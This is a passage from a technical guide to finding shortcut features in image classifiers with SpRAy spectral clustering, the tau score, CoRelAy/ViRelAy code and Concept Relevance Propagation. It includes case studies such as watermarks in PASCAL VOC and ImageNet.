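The area of a group is also an unreliable guide to how varied its strategies are. t-SNE uses a separate distance scale for each map so that all maps have about the same effective number of neighbours (the perplexity). This stretches dense groups and compresses sparse ones, so fifty nearly identical watermark maps can fill as much space as fifty varied maps of horses. Points may overlap, so the auditor should count the maps in a group instead of judging by eye.

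With a low perplexity, t-SNE can arrange even random data in clumps. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also builds its plot mainly from neighbours and needs the same caution. Repeating the plot with other random seeds and perplexities shows which groups are stable. To find out how far a small group really is from the rest, the auditor should measure the distance in the spectral embedding or between the pooled maps.

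The original version of SpRAy computed its t-SNE plot from the similarities between maps but its clusters from the eigenvectors, so the cluster colours did not always match the visible groups. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (journal version 2022), Anders and colleagues plot the spectral embedding instead, so the visible groups correspond more closely to the cluster labels.

### Ranking classes with the tau score

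An auditor can read the eigenvalues for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, but doing so for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet is impractical. Anders and colleagues therefore introduced the tau score (τ), which ranks classes by how well straight boundaries can separate their clusters. A high score means the auditor should inspect that class early.

The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard method that looks for directions in which clusters are far apart and internally compact. It compares two quantities. In one dimension, with μₖ as the mean of cluster k and μ as the mean of all maps, they are

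within-cluster scatter = Σₖ Σ (x − μₖ)², with the inner sum over the maps x in cluster k

between-cluster scatter = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)²

In more dimensions, matrices take the place of the squares. The separability R of a clustering is high if the between-cluster scatter is large relative to the within-cluster scatter. Tau is the average over all the clusterings that the auditor has computed for the class:

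τ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

For the six maps with one edge between the triangles, the second eigenvector's values are 1, 1 and 0.56 in one cluster and −0.56, −1 and −1 in the other. The cluster means are 0.85 and −0.85. The between-cluster scatter is 1.46 and the within-cluster scatter is 0.26, a ratio of about 5.7. Six evenly spaced maps, at 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, would give a ratio of only 1.1 if split in the middle.

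The between-cluster scatter does not depend on the number of maps in each cluster, so a group of five counts as much as one of a thousand. This makes tau suitable for rare artefacts. However, tau is averaged over clusterings with different numbers of clusters, so a class that divides clearly into two clusters may score lower because it divides poorly into ten.

A high score does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, since horses photographed from the side and from the front may also produce distinct maps. A class with a low score may still have a shortcut, because SpRAy can find one only if the model uses it for some of the images and something else for the others. If a model recognises ships by the water in nearly every picture, the maps form one uniform group, and neither tau nor the eigengap indicates a problem. The auditor should therefore also view a few heatmaps from the largest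 cluster of every class.

### Running the analysis in CoRelAy

CoRelAy represents each action in the analysis as a processor, an object with a function and some parameters. A pipeline consists of tasks, such as preparing the maps or clustering them. Each task has a default processor that the user can replace. The following code analyses one class, with `maps` as an array of saved relevance values (images by channels by height by width):

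```python
import h5py
import numpy as np
from corelay.base import Param
from corelay.io.storage import HashedHDF5
from corelay.pipeline.spectral import SpectralClustering
from corelay.processor.affinity import SparseKNN
from corelay.processor.base import Processor
from corelay.processor.clustering import KMeans
from corelay.processor.embedding import EigenDecomposition, TSNEEmbedding
from corelay.processor.flow import Parallel

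class PoolMaps(Processor):
    size = Param(int, 8)

    def function(self, data):
        n, _, height, width = data.shape
        s = self.size
        cells = data.sum(1).reshape(n, height // s, s, width // s, s)
        flat = cells.sum((2, 4)).reshape(n, -1)
        return flat / np.linalg.norm(flat, axis=1, keepdims=True)

with h5py.File('spray.h5', 'a') as file:
    cache = HashedHDF5(file.require_group('cache'))
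    pipeline = SpectralClustering(
        preprocessing=PoolMaps(size=8),
        affinity=SparseKNN(n_neighbors=10, symmetric=True),
        embedding=EigenDecomposition(n_eigval=8, io=cache, is_output=True),
        clustering=Parallel([
            Parallel([KMeans(n_clusters=k, io=cache)
                      for k in range(2, 21)], broadcast=True),
            TSNEEmbedding(io=cache),
        ], broadcast=True, is_output=True),
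    )
    results = pipeline(maps)
```

`PoolMaps` is a custom processor that sums the colour channels, pools the result and normalises it. `Param` declares the cell size with a type and a default value. The code uses the default distance and Laplacian.

`Parallel` passes the same input to several processors. Here, 19 runs of k-means and one t-SNE plot start from the same spectral embedding. Despite the name, the branches do not run at the same time. Another processor, `Sequential`, chains several processors within one task. The `is_output` setting determines which results the pipeline returns, in this case the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the cluster labels and the plot coordinates.

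The `io` setting stores a processor's result in an HDF5 file, a format for large arrays. CoRelAy computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the processor's input and parameters and uses it to look up the result later. If the auditor adds a run with 21 clusters, CoRelAy computes only that run and loads the rest. Changing the number of neighbours usually changes the Laplacian and therefore the input of every later step, so CoRelAy repeats those steps. Editing the function of a custom processor that has a cache changes neither the input nor the parameters, so CoRelAy may return the old result. It is safest to delete the file before running the processor again.

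ViRelAy looks up results by name and needs them in an HDF5 file with a fixed layout. The file has a group for each analysis, and within it a group for each category, usually a class. Each category contains the indices of its images, its embeddings and its clusterings. For each embedding, the file can also store the eigenvalues and the name of the embedding it was computed from, so a t-SNE plot can be traced back to its spectral embedding.

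An auditor could also build the analysis in scikit-learn, the general machine learning library that supplies CoRelAy's k-means and t-SNE code. Both tools run on a single machine and can store intermediate results. Scikit-learn has a ready-made class for spectral clustering, but it returns only the labels and the graph, so the auditor has to compute the eigenvalues separately. A scikit-learn pipeline also runs its steps in a single sequence, so the auditor has to write a loop to compare 19 clusterings, as well as code to export the results to ViRelAy. Scikit-learn is adequate for a single analysis without ViRelAy, but CoRelAy saves work when the auditor wants to vary the settings over many classes. Anders and colleagues also considered Luigi and Apache Airflow, which schedule large batches of jobs, but judged one machine sufficient for SpRAy, even on ImageNet.

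### A test with planted artefacts

In the 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues tested the software on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They paired each class with the one before it, giving ten two-class tasks. For each task, they trained a control model on the original images and a second model on poisoned data, in which half the images of one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey box in the top left corner. They did this five times with different initial weights, for a total of 100 models.

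To test whether the models relied on the box, the researchers added it to every test image of the other class instead. A model that takes the box as a sign of the poisoned class will misclassify these images. All the models trained on poisoned data were less accurate on this test set than their controls, so models had learned the shortcut in every task.

The researchers then computed maps for the poisoned class with EpsilonGammaBox, clustered them with HDBSCAN on the spectral embedding and calculated tau. They expected higher scores for the models with the shortcut. Tau rose considerably in some tasks, but less consistently than accuracy fell. Anders and colleagues say this matches their expectation, but the score missed some models that clearly relied on the box.

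The conditions were also easier than in most audits. The box always looked the same, never moved and appeared in half the images, so the two groups were equally large. A natural artefact may occur in only 1 per cent of a class and vary in form. The researchers could also compare each model with a clean control, whereas an auditor usually has only one model and must compare tau between classes that differ in many other ways. These differences could easily hide a shortcut that raises the score of one class slightly.

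The test does not show how often a person would miss the box. Anders and colleagues report tau but not how closely the clusters matched the poisoned images, and someone looking at the plots might recognise a group that the score does not single out. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label images for later correction of the model, and found that it works poorly with complex features and when one of the groups is very small. They work at the Technical University of Berlin, like several of SpRAy's developers, but their result does not favour the method.

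Tau therefore helps an auditor decide which classes to inspect first, but not which to skip. If there are only a few dozen classes, the auditor should inspect the plots for all of them. With a thousand, it makes sense to inspect the top-ranked classes and a random sample of low-scoring ones. An auditor who can retrain the model can also plant an artefact in 1, 5 and 20 per cent of a class to see how common it must be before SpRAy finds it.

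## Inspecting clusters and confirming a shortcut

A cluster analysis produces coordinates, cluster labels and eigenvalues, but none of these show what the images in a group have in common. The auditor uses ViRelAy to look for the shared feature, then changes some images to test whether the model depends on it.

### Preparing a ViRelAy project

In the 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues list five parts of a ViRelAy project:

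| Part | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Folder with one subfolder per class, or HDF5 file | The images that the auditor analysed |
| Label map | JSON file | The number and name of each class, and its WordNet ID if it has one |
| Attribution file | HDF5 file | Relevance maps, true labels and class scores |
| Analysis file | HDF5 file | Embeddings and clusterings |
| Project file | YAML text file | Paths to the other files, image size, rescaling method, and names of the model and attribution method |

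ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database. An HDF5 file stores images of equal size in a single array and images of different sizes in a group, each under its own ID. The attribution file is arranged the same way. Its entries must match the images one to one, or the heatmaps will appear with the wrong photographs.

The following code writes the attribution and analysis files for the "sorrel" class, using `maps` and `results` from the CoRelAy example:

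```python
with h5py.File('attribution.h5', 'w') as file:
    file['attribution'] = maps     # images x channels x height x width
    file['label'] = labels         # true class number of each image
    file['prediction'] = scores    # images x classes

(eigenvalues, spectral), (kmeans, tsne) = results
with h5py.File('analysis.h5', 'w') as file:
    category = file.create_group('spray/n02389026')
    category['index'] = np.arange(len(maps))
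    category['embedding/spectral'] = spectral
    category['embedding/spectral'].attrs['eigenvalue'] = eigenvalues
    category['embedding/tsne'] = tsne
    category['embedding/tsne'].attrs['embedding'] = 'spectral'
    for k, clusters in zip(range(2, 21), kmeans):
        category[f'cluster/kmeans-{k:02d}'] = clusters
```

The group name `n02389026` is the WordNet ID of "sorrel". If the project covers several classes, `index` has to contain the positions of the sorrel images in the whole dataset.

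A ViRelAy project can include several analyses but maps from only one attribution method. ViRelAy can open several projects as tabs, so an auditor who has also computed maps with a second composite can put them in a second project and switch between the two.

### From a cluster to its images

The centre of the screen shows the embedding, with one point per image and one colour per cluster. The eigenvalues and a list of clusters with their image counts appear next to it. When the auditor selects points, some of their images appear at the bottom. A menu switches these between the original photographs, the heatmaps and an overlay of each heatmap on a grey version of its photograph. The overlay works best for coarse heatmaps, because it shows which object lies under a patch of relevance. Fine lines of relevance are easier to see in the plain heatmap.

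Suppose a class of 1,300 images has a group of 13 at the edge of the plot. The auditor selects the group, looks at the photographs first and lists everything they share, such as a watermark, a white background and a truck seen from the left. The heatmap overlay then shows which of these features receive relevance. The auditor should also view images from the main group. If 40 of them carry the same watermark but their heatmaps show no relevance on it, the model may use the watermark only when the truck is hard to recognise.

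To record the finding, the auditor can export the current view as a small JSON file, which contains the selected analysis, class, clustering, embedding, colours, display mode and points. Importing the file restores the view. ViRelAy can also put the same information in a link for a colleague. Neither the file nor the link contains the images or maps, so the colleague needs access to the same project. The auditor should archive the project with the export and keep separate notes on why the cluster seemed suspicious.

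Captum's viewer, Captum Insights, also shows images with their attributions and predicted probabilities. It does not display embeddings or clusters, so it is better suited to checking individual predictions than to searching a dataset.

### The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC

Anders and colleagues demonstrate the search on PASCAL VOC 2007 by repeating the earlier analysis of the Fisher vector classifier. This classifier is not a neural network. It describes small image patches by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Since Zennit is designed for PyTorch networks, the example is a better demonstration of the clustering and the viewer than of Zennit.

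In the t-SNE plot for "bird", the points form one fairly uniform group. The plot for "horse" has a large group and several smaller, separate ones. Anders and colleagues selected a drop-shaped group at the bottom and found a copyright notice at the lower edge of its images. The overlay showed most of the relevance on the notice. The other outlying groups had the same kind of artefact, each with a slightly different notice.

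Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this finding was already known. The example shows that the software can reproduce it, but not how often someone unaware of the notices would spot them.

The uniform plot for "bird" doesn't mean the model recognises birds well. Lapuschkin and colleagues report the average precision of the Fisher vector classifier and a deep network for each class. Average precision is 100 per cent if a model ranks every image containing the object above every image without it.

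| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | Main features in the Fisher vector maps | Main features in the deep network's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright notice, hurdles | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water | Outline of the boat, sails |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | Aeroplane and empty sky | Aeroplane, padding at the border |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | – | – |
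| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

"Bird" is one of the Fisher vector classifier's weaker classes, even though the maps for that class look alike. On "horse", the two models have almost equal scores, although the notice strongly affects only one model's predictions. An auditor who compared only these scores would probably investigate "bird" and leave "horse" alone.

The notices come from a single online archive of horse photographs. Besides the two groups of pictures with notices, SpRAy found two more strategies for "horse". One relies on the horse and its rider, and the other on hurdles and similar objects from riding competitions.

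In the Fisher vector maps for "boat", boats that hide the water receive negative relevance, and so does a person who hides it. The Fisher vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", but in the deep network the outline of the wreck still supported "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector classifier describes the whole image, three strips of it and its four quarters separately, which makes a feature such as "text at the bottom" easy to learn. It was also trained only on PASCAL VOC, while the deep network was first trained on ImageNet, which includes related classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep networks in general are less prone to shortcuts, and this one had learned a shortcut that used the padding.

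### Artefacts in ImageNet, ISIC 2019 and Adience

ImageNet is a harder test because nobody had a list of its artefacts beforehand. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, the first version of the preprint later called *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, searched its training images using a VGG-16 network. To test several of the artefacts they found, they later added each one to every validation image in a subset of 100 classes:

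| Class | Feature shared by the cluster | Accuracy with the feature in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Collapses |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle | Clearly lower than after correcting the model |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Head of a shop mannequin | Changes little |
| Stole | Rounded corners of the picture | Changes little |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the lower left corner | Changes little |
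| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark in the lower right corner | Changes little |

The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because the cluster was far from the rest and its heatmaps highlighted the watermark. The Alibaba watermark also occurs in many other classes, so it is weak evidence that a picture shows a carton. It is also small and close to the edge, and the researchers suspect that cropping often removed it during training.

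They found other candidates in "mountain bike" (a grey border with a watermark), "ocarina" (a coloured pattern) and "laptop". The laptop cluster contains computer-generated pictures of the same lid, seen from the same angle against a white background, with different designs printed on it. For "swimming trunks", the groups were easiest to separate in the fourth layer they examined, where one cluster consisted of men's bare upper bodies.

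The other two datasets are closer to applications where errors harm people. ISIC 2019 is a collection of skin lesion images, and the artefact is a coloured plaster. If plasters appear mainly beside harmless moles in the training data, a model may classify a melanoma as harmless because there is a plaster next to it. The network trained on Adience predicts gender from photographs of faces, and the artefact is a shirt collar. If collars are more common on one gender in the photographs, the model will tend to misclassify people who dress differently.

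### Testing what a cluster suggests

An auditor who finds such a cluster might claim that its maps differ from the others, that the model uses the shared feature, or that using the feature makes the model worse. These claims need different tests:

| Claim | Test | Result that speaks against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The maps differ | Repeat the analysis with other propagation rules and clustering settings | The group disappears |
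| The model uses the feature | Remove the feature from some images and add it to others | The score changes no more than after a comparable edit |
| Using the feature harms performance | Count errors on images where the feature and the class do not go together | The model makes no more errors than on ordinary images |

#### Whether the maps differ

The horse clusters in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues pass the first test. The researchers pooled the maps to a 20 by 20 grid and obtained similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

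Clustering the photographs themselves provided a useful control. For "horse", the photographs and the deep network's maps each formed essentially one connected group, and only the Fisher vector maps split into several. The split therefore reflects how the Fisher vector classifier uses the photographs. If the photographs had formed the same groups as the maps, the clusters might have reflected little more than similar composition.

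Different maps do not always mean that the model depends on the feature. In the later version of the ImageNet preprint, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit, then tested the network on images that all had this colour. Six networks produced clearly separate groups of maps. Five of them fell below 30 per cent accuracy on the coloured images, so they had learned the shortcut. The sixth, trained with a coloured 1, was much less affected. The network trained with a coloured 8 often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its maps did not form separate groups. Across the ten networks, clustering gave one apparent false alarm and missed one shortcut, under much simpler conditions than in a photograph collection.

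#### Whether the model uses the feature

Adding a watermark is easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath. The auditor copies it from an affected image and blends it into clean ones:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × watermark pixel

The opacity α is 0 outside the letters and 1 where the watermark is fully opaque. The following code adds a watermark to images of other classes and measures the change in the "garbage truck" score:

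```python
def paste(images, mark, alpha, row, col):
    images = images.clone()
    height, width = alpha.shape
    area = (..., slice(row, row + height), slice(col, col + width))
    images[area] = (1 - alpha) * images[area] + alpha * mark
    return images

order = torch.randperm(alpha.numel())
mixed_mark = mark.flatten(1)[:, order].view_as(mark)
mixed_alpha = alpha.flatten()[order].view_as(alpha)

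with torch.no_grad():
    before = model(clean)[:, truck]
    real = model(paste(clean, mark, alpha, 200, 8))[:, truck]
    mixed = model(paste(clean, mixed_mark, mixed_alpha, 200, 8))[:, truck]
print((real - before).mean(), (mixed - before).mean())
```

`clean` contains normalised images without the watermark, and `mark` contains the watermark's pixels with the same normalisation. The second edit shuffles these pixels, which keeps their colours and the area they cover but removes the letters. If the real watermark raises the score by 3 and the scrambled one by 2.5, most of the effect comes from placing any small patch there. If the scrambled one raises it by only 0.2, the model responds to the watermark's shape.

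Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the copyright notice by removing it from horse pictures and adding it to Ferrari pictures. Removing it barely affected the deep network. They tested the padding more systematically, on all the aeroplane pictures and about 4,700 others. The original padding repeated the border pixels. They replaced it with a mirror image of the picture, sky blue, a random single colour or random noise, or cropped the picture instead.

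On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, while sky blue lowered it less than cropping and much less than a random colour. On other pictures, mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score, while a suitable single colour raised it. The effect was larger with padding above and below than at the sides. These differences support the explanation that the network had learned to treat an even, sky-like strip above and below the picture as a sign of an aeroplane.

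Mannequin heads, plasters and collars vary too much for a single patch to represent them. For such artefacts, Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish affected from unaffected images by their activations in a hidden layer. They then shift the activations of other images in the direction that this classifier associates with the artefact. For the mannequin heads, they report average class scores after dividing each image's scores by the largest absolute one:

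| Score | Unchanged | Shifted towards "mannequin head" |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Stole | 0.11 | 0.53 |

These values are for the fourth layer, where the shift put "stole" ahead of the true class on average, but at the tenth layer it did not. The test shows that the network responds to this direction as evidence for "stole", but the direction might represent something else in the same pictures, such as the plain background of a shop photograph. Anders and colleagues therefore compute relevance maps for the linear classifier itself. In their examples, these maps highlight the intended artefact, which makes the interpretation more plausible, although this check again depends on someone looking at heatmaps.

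#### Whether the feature does harm

A shortcut can improve the results on an ordinary test set. The networks trained on partly coloured digits reached about 99 per cent accuracy on a test set in which a fifth of the images of the same digit had the colour, about 0.02 percentage points better than on test images without any colour. The harm appeared only when the colour and the digit no longer went together. When every test image had the colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten digits.

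A model can use a feature without any effect on its accuracy. Suppose a watermark raises the "garbage truck" score of a horse picture from 2 to 6, while the "horse" score is 15. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change. The result for garbage trucks therefore suggests that the watermark does little harm in those 100 classes, but not that it has no effect on the network's scores. On a blurred or unusual picture, where the leading scores are closer together, the same increase could change the prediction.

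A fall in accuracy can also exaggerate the harm from a shortcut. Anders and colleagues note that for many jigsaw pictures, the outlines of the pieces are the only feature that defines the class. A person shown a photograph of a dog with puzzle outlines across it might also call it a jigsaw puzzle. The sharp drop in accuracy shows that the model uses the outlines, but many of the errors are debatable.

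Whether a strategy is harmful also depends on where people use the model. The Video Pinball network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied never uses the flippers. It moves the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudges the table so that the ball keeps scoring. This works very well in the video game, but a real machine would end the turn after a few strong movements. The researchers also warn that the aeroplane detector could raise false alarms if a camera points at the sky. They report changes in the detector's score but not the number of false alarms, so the size of that problem remains unknown.

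### Mistakes in reading clusters and heatmaps

The most distinct cluster is often harmless. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the class's separability showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32. An auditor would miss the upper bodies by stopping after the first harmless cluster, or raise two false alarms first by reporting every distinct cluster.

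The laptop cluster is harder to judge. Anders and colleagues count the lid as an artefact, but a lid is part of a laptop. The pictures may form a cluster mainly because they are nearly identical. When the researchers added the lid's direction to the pixels of other images, the scores for "laptop" and for the true class both fell, although the balance shifted towards "laptop". An auditor could reasonably report the cluster as a near-duplicate problem in the data and leave open whether the model needs correcting.

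Relevance outside the object is not always a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the deep network relied relatively heavily on context for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together in PASCAL VOC. People on board also counted towards "boat", and almost a third of the boat pictures include a person. This reliance on context may be acceptable if the model will mainly process similar photographs. If it has to find empty boats in a harbour, the auditor should test it on boat pictures without people.

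Even a careful comparison of subgroups can mislead when features occur together. In PASCAL VOC, the researchers compared how many horses the models found in pictures with and without a hurdle, and both models seemed to depend on hurdles. But pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. The researchers concluded that the network ignores the hurdle. That conclusion depends on the heatmaps, and editing the hurdle out of the pictures would test it more directly.

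Some artefacts, such as a colour cast, a particular resolution or the noise of one scanner, cover the whole image, so no single region of the heatmap stands out. In the digit experiment, the coloured pixels also formed the digit. A heatmap summed over the three colour channels would have shown relevance on the digit whether the network used its shape or its colour, so Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate in the cluster analysis. To test for a whole-image artefact, the auditor has to change the entire image, for example by giving one hospital's microscope slides the colour balance of another's.

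An auditor's expectations can lead them to miss a shortcut or to see one that isn't there. Researchers used PASCAL VOC as a benchmark for years and overlooked the copyright notices visible in its pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people looked only at the labelled objects. An auditor who knows about watermarks is more likely to mistake any relevance near text for a shortcut. In the carton pictures, for instance, a coarse heatmap cannot show whether the relevance belongs to the characters in the middle or to the cardboard behind them.

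Expert knowledge helps with this judgement but cannot replace the test. For pathology, Innani and colleagues distinguish causal validity, meaning that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, from causability, meaning that the explanation helps a specialist reach a clinically sound understanding. An explanation can have either without the other. If covering the edge of a slide changes a cancer prediction, an explanation that highlights the edge has causal validity, but no pathologist would accept the edge as a sign of cancer. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants to find explanations like this one, and would discard them by keeping only those that made sense to specialists.

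Some artefacts, such as the blue padding, are not in the original images, so a specialist who reviews only those images cannot find them. The 2025 study *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* attributes a shortcut to the software step that removes the skull from brain scans. Auditors should therefore load ViRelAy with the exact images the model receives, after cropping, padding and any other processing.

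Ideally, the person who judges the clusters should not be the one who chose the analysis settings. Anders and colleagues checked their ranking of ImageNet classes against their own, admittedly subjective, judgement of which classes contained artefacts. A simple precaution is to mix images from the suspicious cluster and the main group, hide the cluster labels and ask a second person how the images differ. The auditor should also write down in advance whether they expect the score to rise or fall when the feature is added or removed, because almost any change is easy to explain afterwards.

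## Tracing relevance through learned concepts

A heatmap can show that a bird's head supported the prediction "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. But the head has a black eye and a red stripe, and the heatmap doesn't show whether the model used their colour, their shape or both. Similarly, when a watermark lies on grass, relevance there could be due to the letters or the grass.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* addresses this problem with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which splits a relevance map among the channels of a hidden layer. In CRP, a concept is whatever a channel responds to, such as fur or a red spot. For the flicker, the most relevant concept was the dotted texture of the plumage. Channels for red spots and black eyes accounted for much of the relevance on the head, and the red-spot channel also responded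 to a red strip in the tail. Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote both this paper and the later one on prototypes described below, so the evidence for these two methods comes from LRP's developers.

### Following one channel to the pixels

CRP adds one operation to the backward pass:

1. Propagate the class score back to a chosen hidden layer with the usual rules.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions in the image.
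3. Keep the relevance of one channel and set that of all the others to zero.
4. Continue to the pixels with the usual rules.

With LRP-0, the step below the chosen layer becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for all others.

Suppose a "horse" score of 10 passes through three channels, which respond to fur, letters and grass and have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. For the letters map, the auditor sets the 6 and the 1 to zero and propagates only the 3. Repeating this for each channel might give the following result:

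| Region | Fur map | Letters map | Grass map | Ordinary map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Lower left corner | 0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Rest of the picture | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The ordinary map assigns the corner a relevance of 2.9, and the channel maps show that 2.5 of this comes from the letters. The letters channel also responds a little to the horse, perhaps to the thin straps of its bridle. The channel maps add up to the ordinary map because every rule multiplies the incoming relevance by shares that the forward pass has already fixed.

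An auditor can also keep several channels at once. The map for several channels in the same layer is the sum of their individual maps. If the channels are in two different layers, only relevance that passes through selected channels in both layers reaches the pixels. In a picture of a bee-eater, tracing relevance this way separated an "animal on branch" channel into lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, among others.

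As in ordinary heatmaps, the brightest region may not have the most relevance in total. In a picture of a dog, the eye looked brighter than the fur, but the fur channel had more relevance in total.

The following function applies the method to the last convolution of the VGG-16 from the Zennit example:

```python
def explain(channel=None):
    record = []

    def edit(r):
        record.append(r.sum((2, 3))[0].detach())
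        if channel is not None:
            mask = torch.zeros_like(r)
            mask[:, channel] = 1
            return r * mask

    def watch(module, inputs, output):
        output.register_hook(edit)

    handle = model.features[40].register_forward_hook(watch)
    with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
        scores, relevance = attributor(image, start)
    handle.remove()
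    score = scores[0, label].item()
    return relevance.detach() * score, record[0] * score

whole, channels = explain()
part, _ = explain(channels.argmax().item())
```

`channels` contains the relevance of each of the layer's 512 channels, and `part` is the pixel map for the most relevant one.

### Choosing example images

A channel is identified only by a number, so the auditor needs example images to find out what it responds to. The usual method, activation maximisation, selects the images in a dataset that activate the channel most. Relevance maximisation selects the images where the channel has the most relevance for a class.

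Activation maximisation and relevance maximisation select different images because later layers may ignore or suppress a strong activation. Suppose the next neuron is a ReLU neuron that adds our channel's activation and subtracts a second channel's. In one image the activations are 10 and 12, so the result is −2, the neuron stays inactive and our channel gets no relevance from it. In another image they are 5 and 1, and the neuron outputs 4. If its relevance is also 4, LRP-0 gives our channel 5 and the second channel −1. Activation maximisation therefore ranks the first image higher, and relevance maximisation the second.

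The CRP paper gives several examples from trained networks:

| Channel | Highest activation | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 350 in a late layer of VGG-16 | Brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | Alligators, crocodiles, limousines |
| 361 in a VGG-16 with batch normalisation | Spider webs, whiskers | Written characters |
| 55 in the first layer of a ResNet-34 for birds | Green areas | Yellow areas |

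Channel 350 was most relevant in a picture of an alligator, where it ranked second in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute relevance. It was most active in a picture of an ambulance, where it ranked only 27th in relevance, with 0.8 per cent. An auditor who looked only at the highest activations would take the channel for a car detector and miss its role in recognising reptiles.

The researchers found a shortcut involving watermarks by studying channel 361. They began with a picture of a safe whose heatmap highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark, and ranked the channels by their relevance in that band. They then searched for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant. They found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", often so faint that a person could easily overlook them. They also set the 20 most relevant channels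 for the band to zero, one after another, and found that these channels helped the model recognise the safe but were not decisive.

Relevance maximisation also depends less than activation maximisation on how the auditor summarises a channel. Summing the channel's values over the image favours widespread textures, while taking the maximum favours small objects. For one channel that the model uses mainly for sea creatures and divers, the highest single activations came mostly from pictures of dogs' legs, but both the sum and the maximum of relevance selected maritime scenes. The activation examples can still be useful because they show what else might trigger the channel.

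### Computing time and storage

The zennit-crp package, which builds on Zennit, computes channel maps and collects example images. It can also crop an example to the area that a neuron receives input from and black out the parts with little relevance. Cropping and masking help because people tend to notice the most striking object in a picture, even when the channel responds to something else.

The researchers timed version 0.6.0 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16:

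| Task | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Find the example images, once per model | 27 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Crop and mask them, once per model | 50 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Explain one image with its main channels | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Compute maps for all 512 channels of one layer | 11.6 seconds | 8 seconds |

They used Zennit 0.4.6 and PyTorch 1.13.1, so an auditor with newer versions should check compatibility first.

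The thirteen layers have 4,224 channels, so storing one four-byte relevance total per channel and image takes about 845 MB for the whole validation set. Full-size pixel maps for the 512 channels of just one layer take about 103 MB per image, or 134 GB for a class of 1,300 images. It is therefore better to save the channel totals and compute pixel maps only when needed.

Only a few channels need close inspection. Averaged over 250 images, 100 of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG-16 accounted for 95 per cent of the relevance supporting the prediction. Setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero reduced the class score by 95 per cent. However, as with black squares in pixel flipping, removing channels can put the network in a state that did not occur in training, so the drop may overstate the channels' importance.

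In a ResNet, the choice of layer also matters because much of the relevance can bypass a layer through the skip connections. One layer of a ResNet-34 received about 52 per cent of the relevance and another only 0.6 per cent. When every channel in the latter was switched off, the model kept more than 80 per cent of its original confidence on average.

### A test with people

To test whether these explanations help people understand a model, the researchers trained two VGG-16 networks on images with a black border. In the first network's training data, the border appeared in only 30 classes, and the network learned to rely on it. In the second's, it appeared in every class, so it was of little use for telling classes apart. Cropping the border lowered the first network's class score by 31.2 per cent on average, compared with 0.3 per cent for the second.

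The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven per network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
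| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer. People did best with the explanations they found least clear, and were most confident with explanations that left them performing little better than chance. Ease of reading is therefore a poor reason to choose a method.

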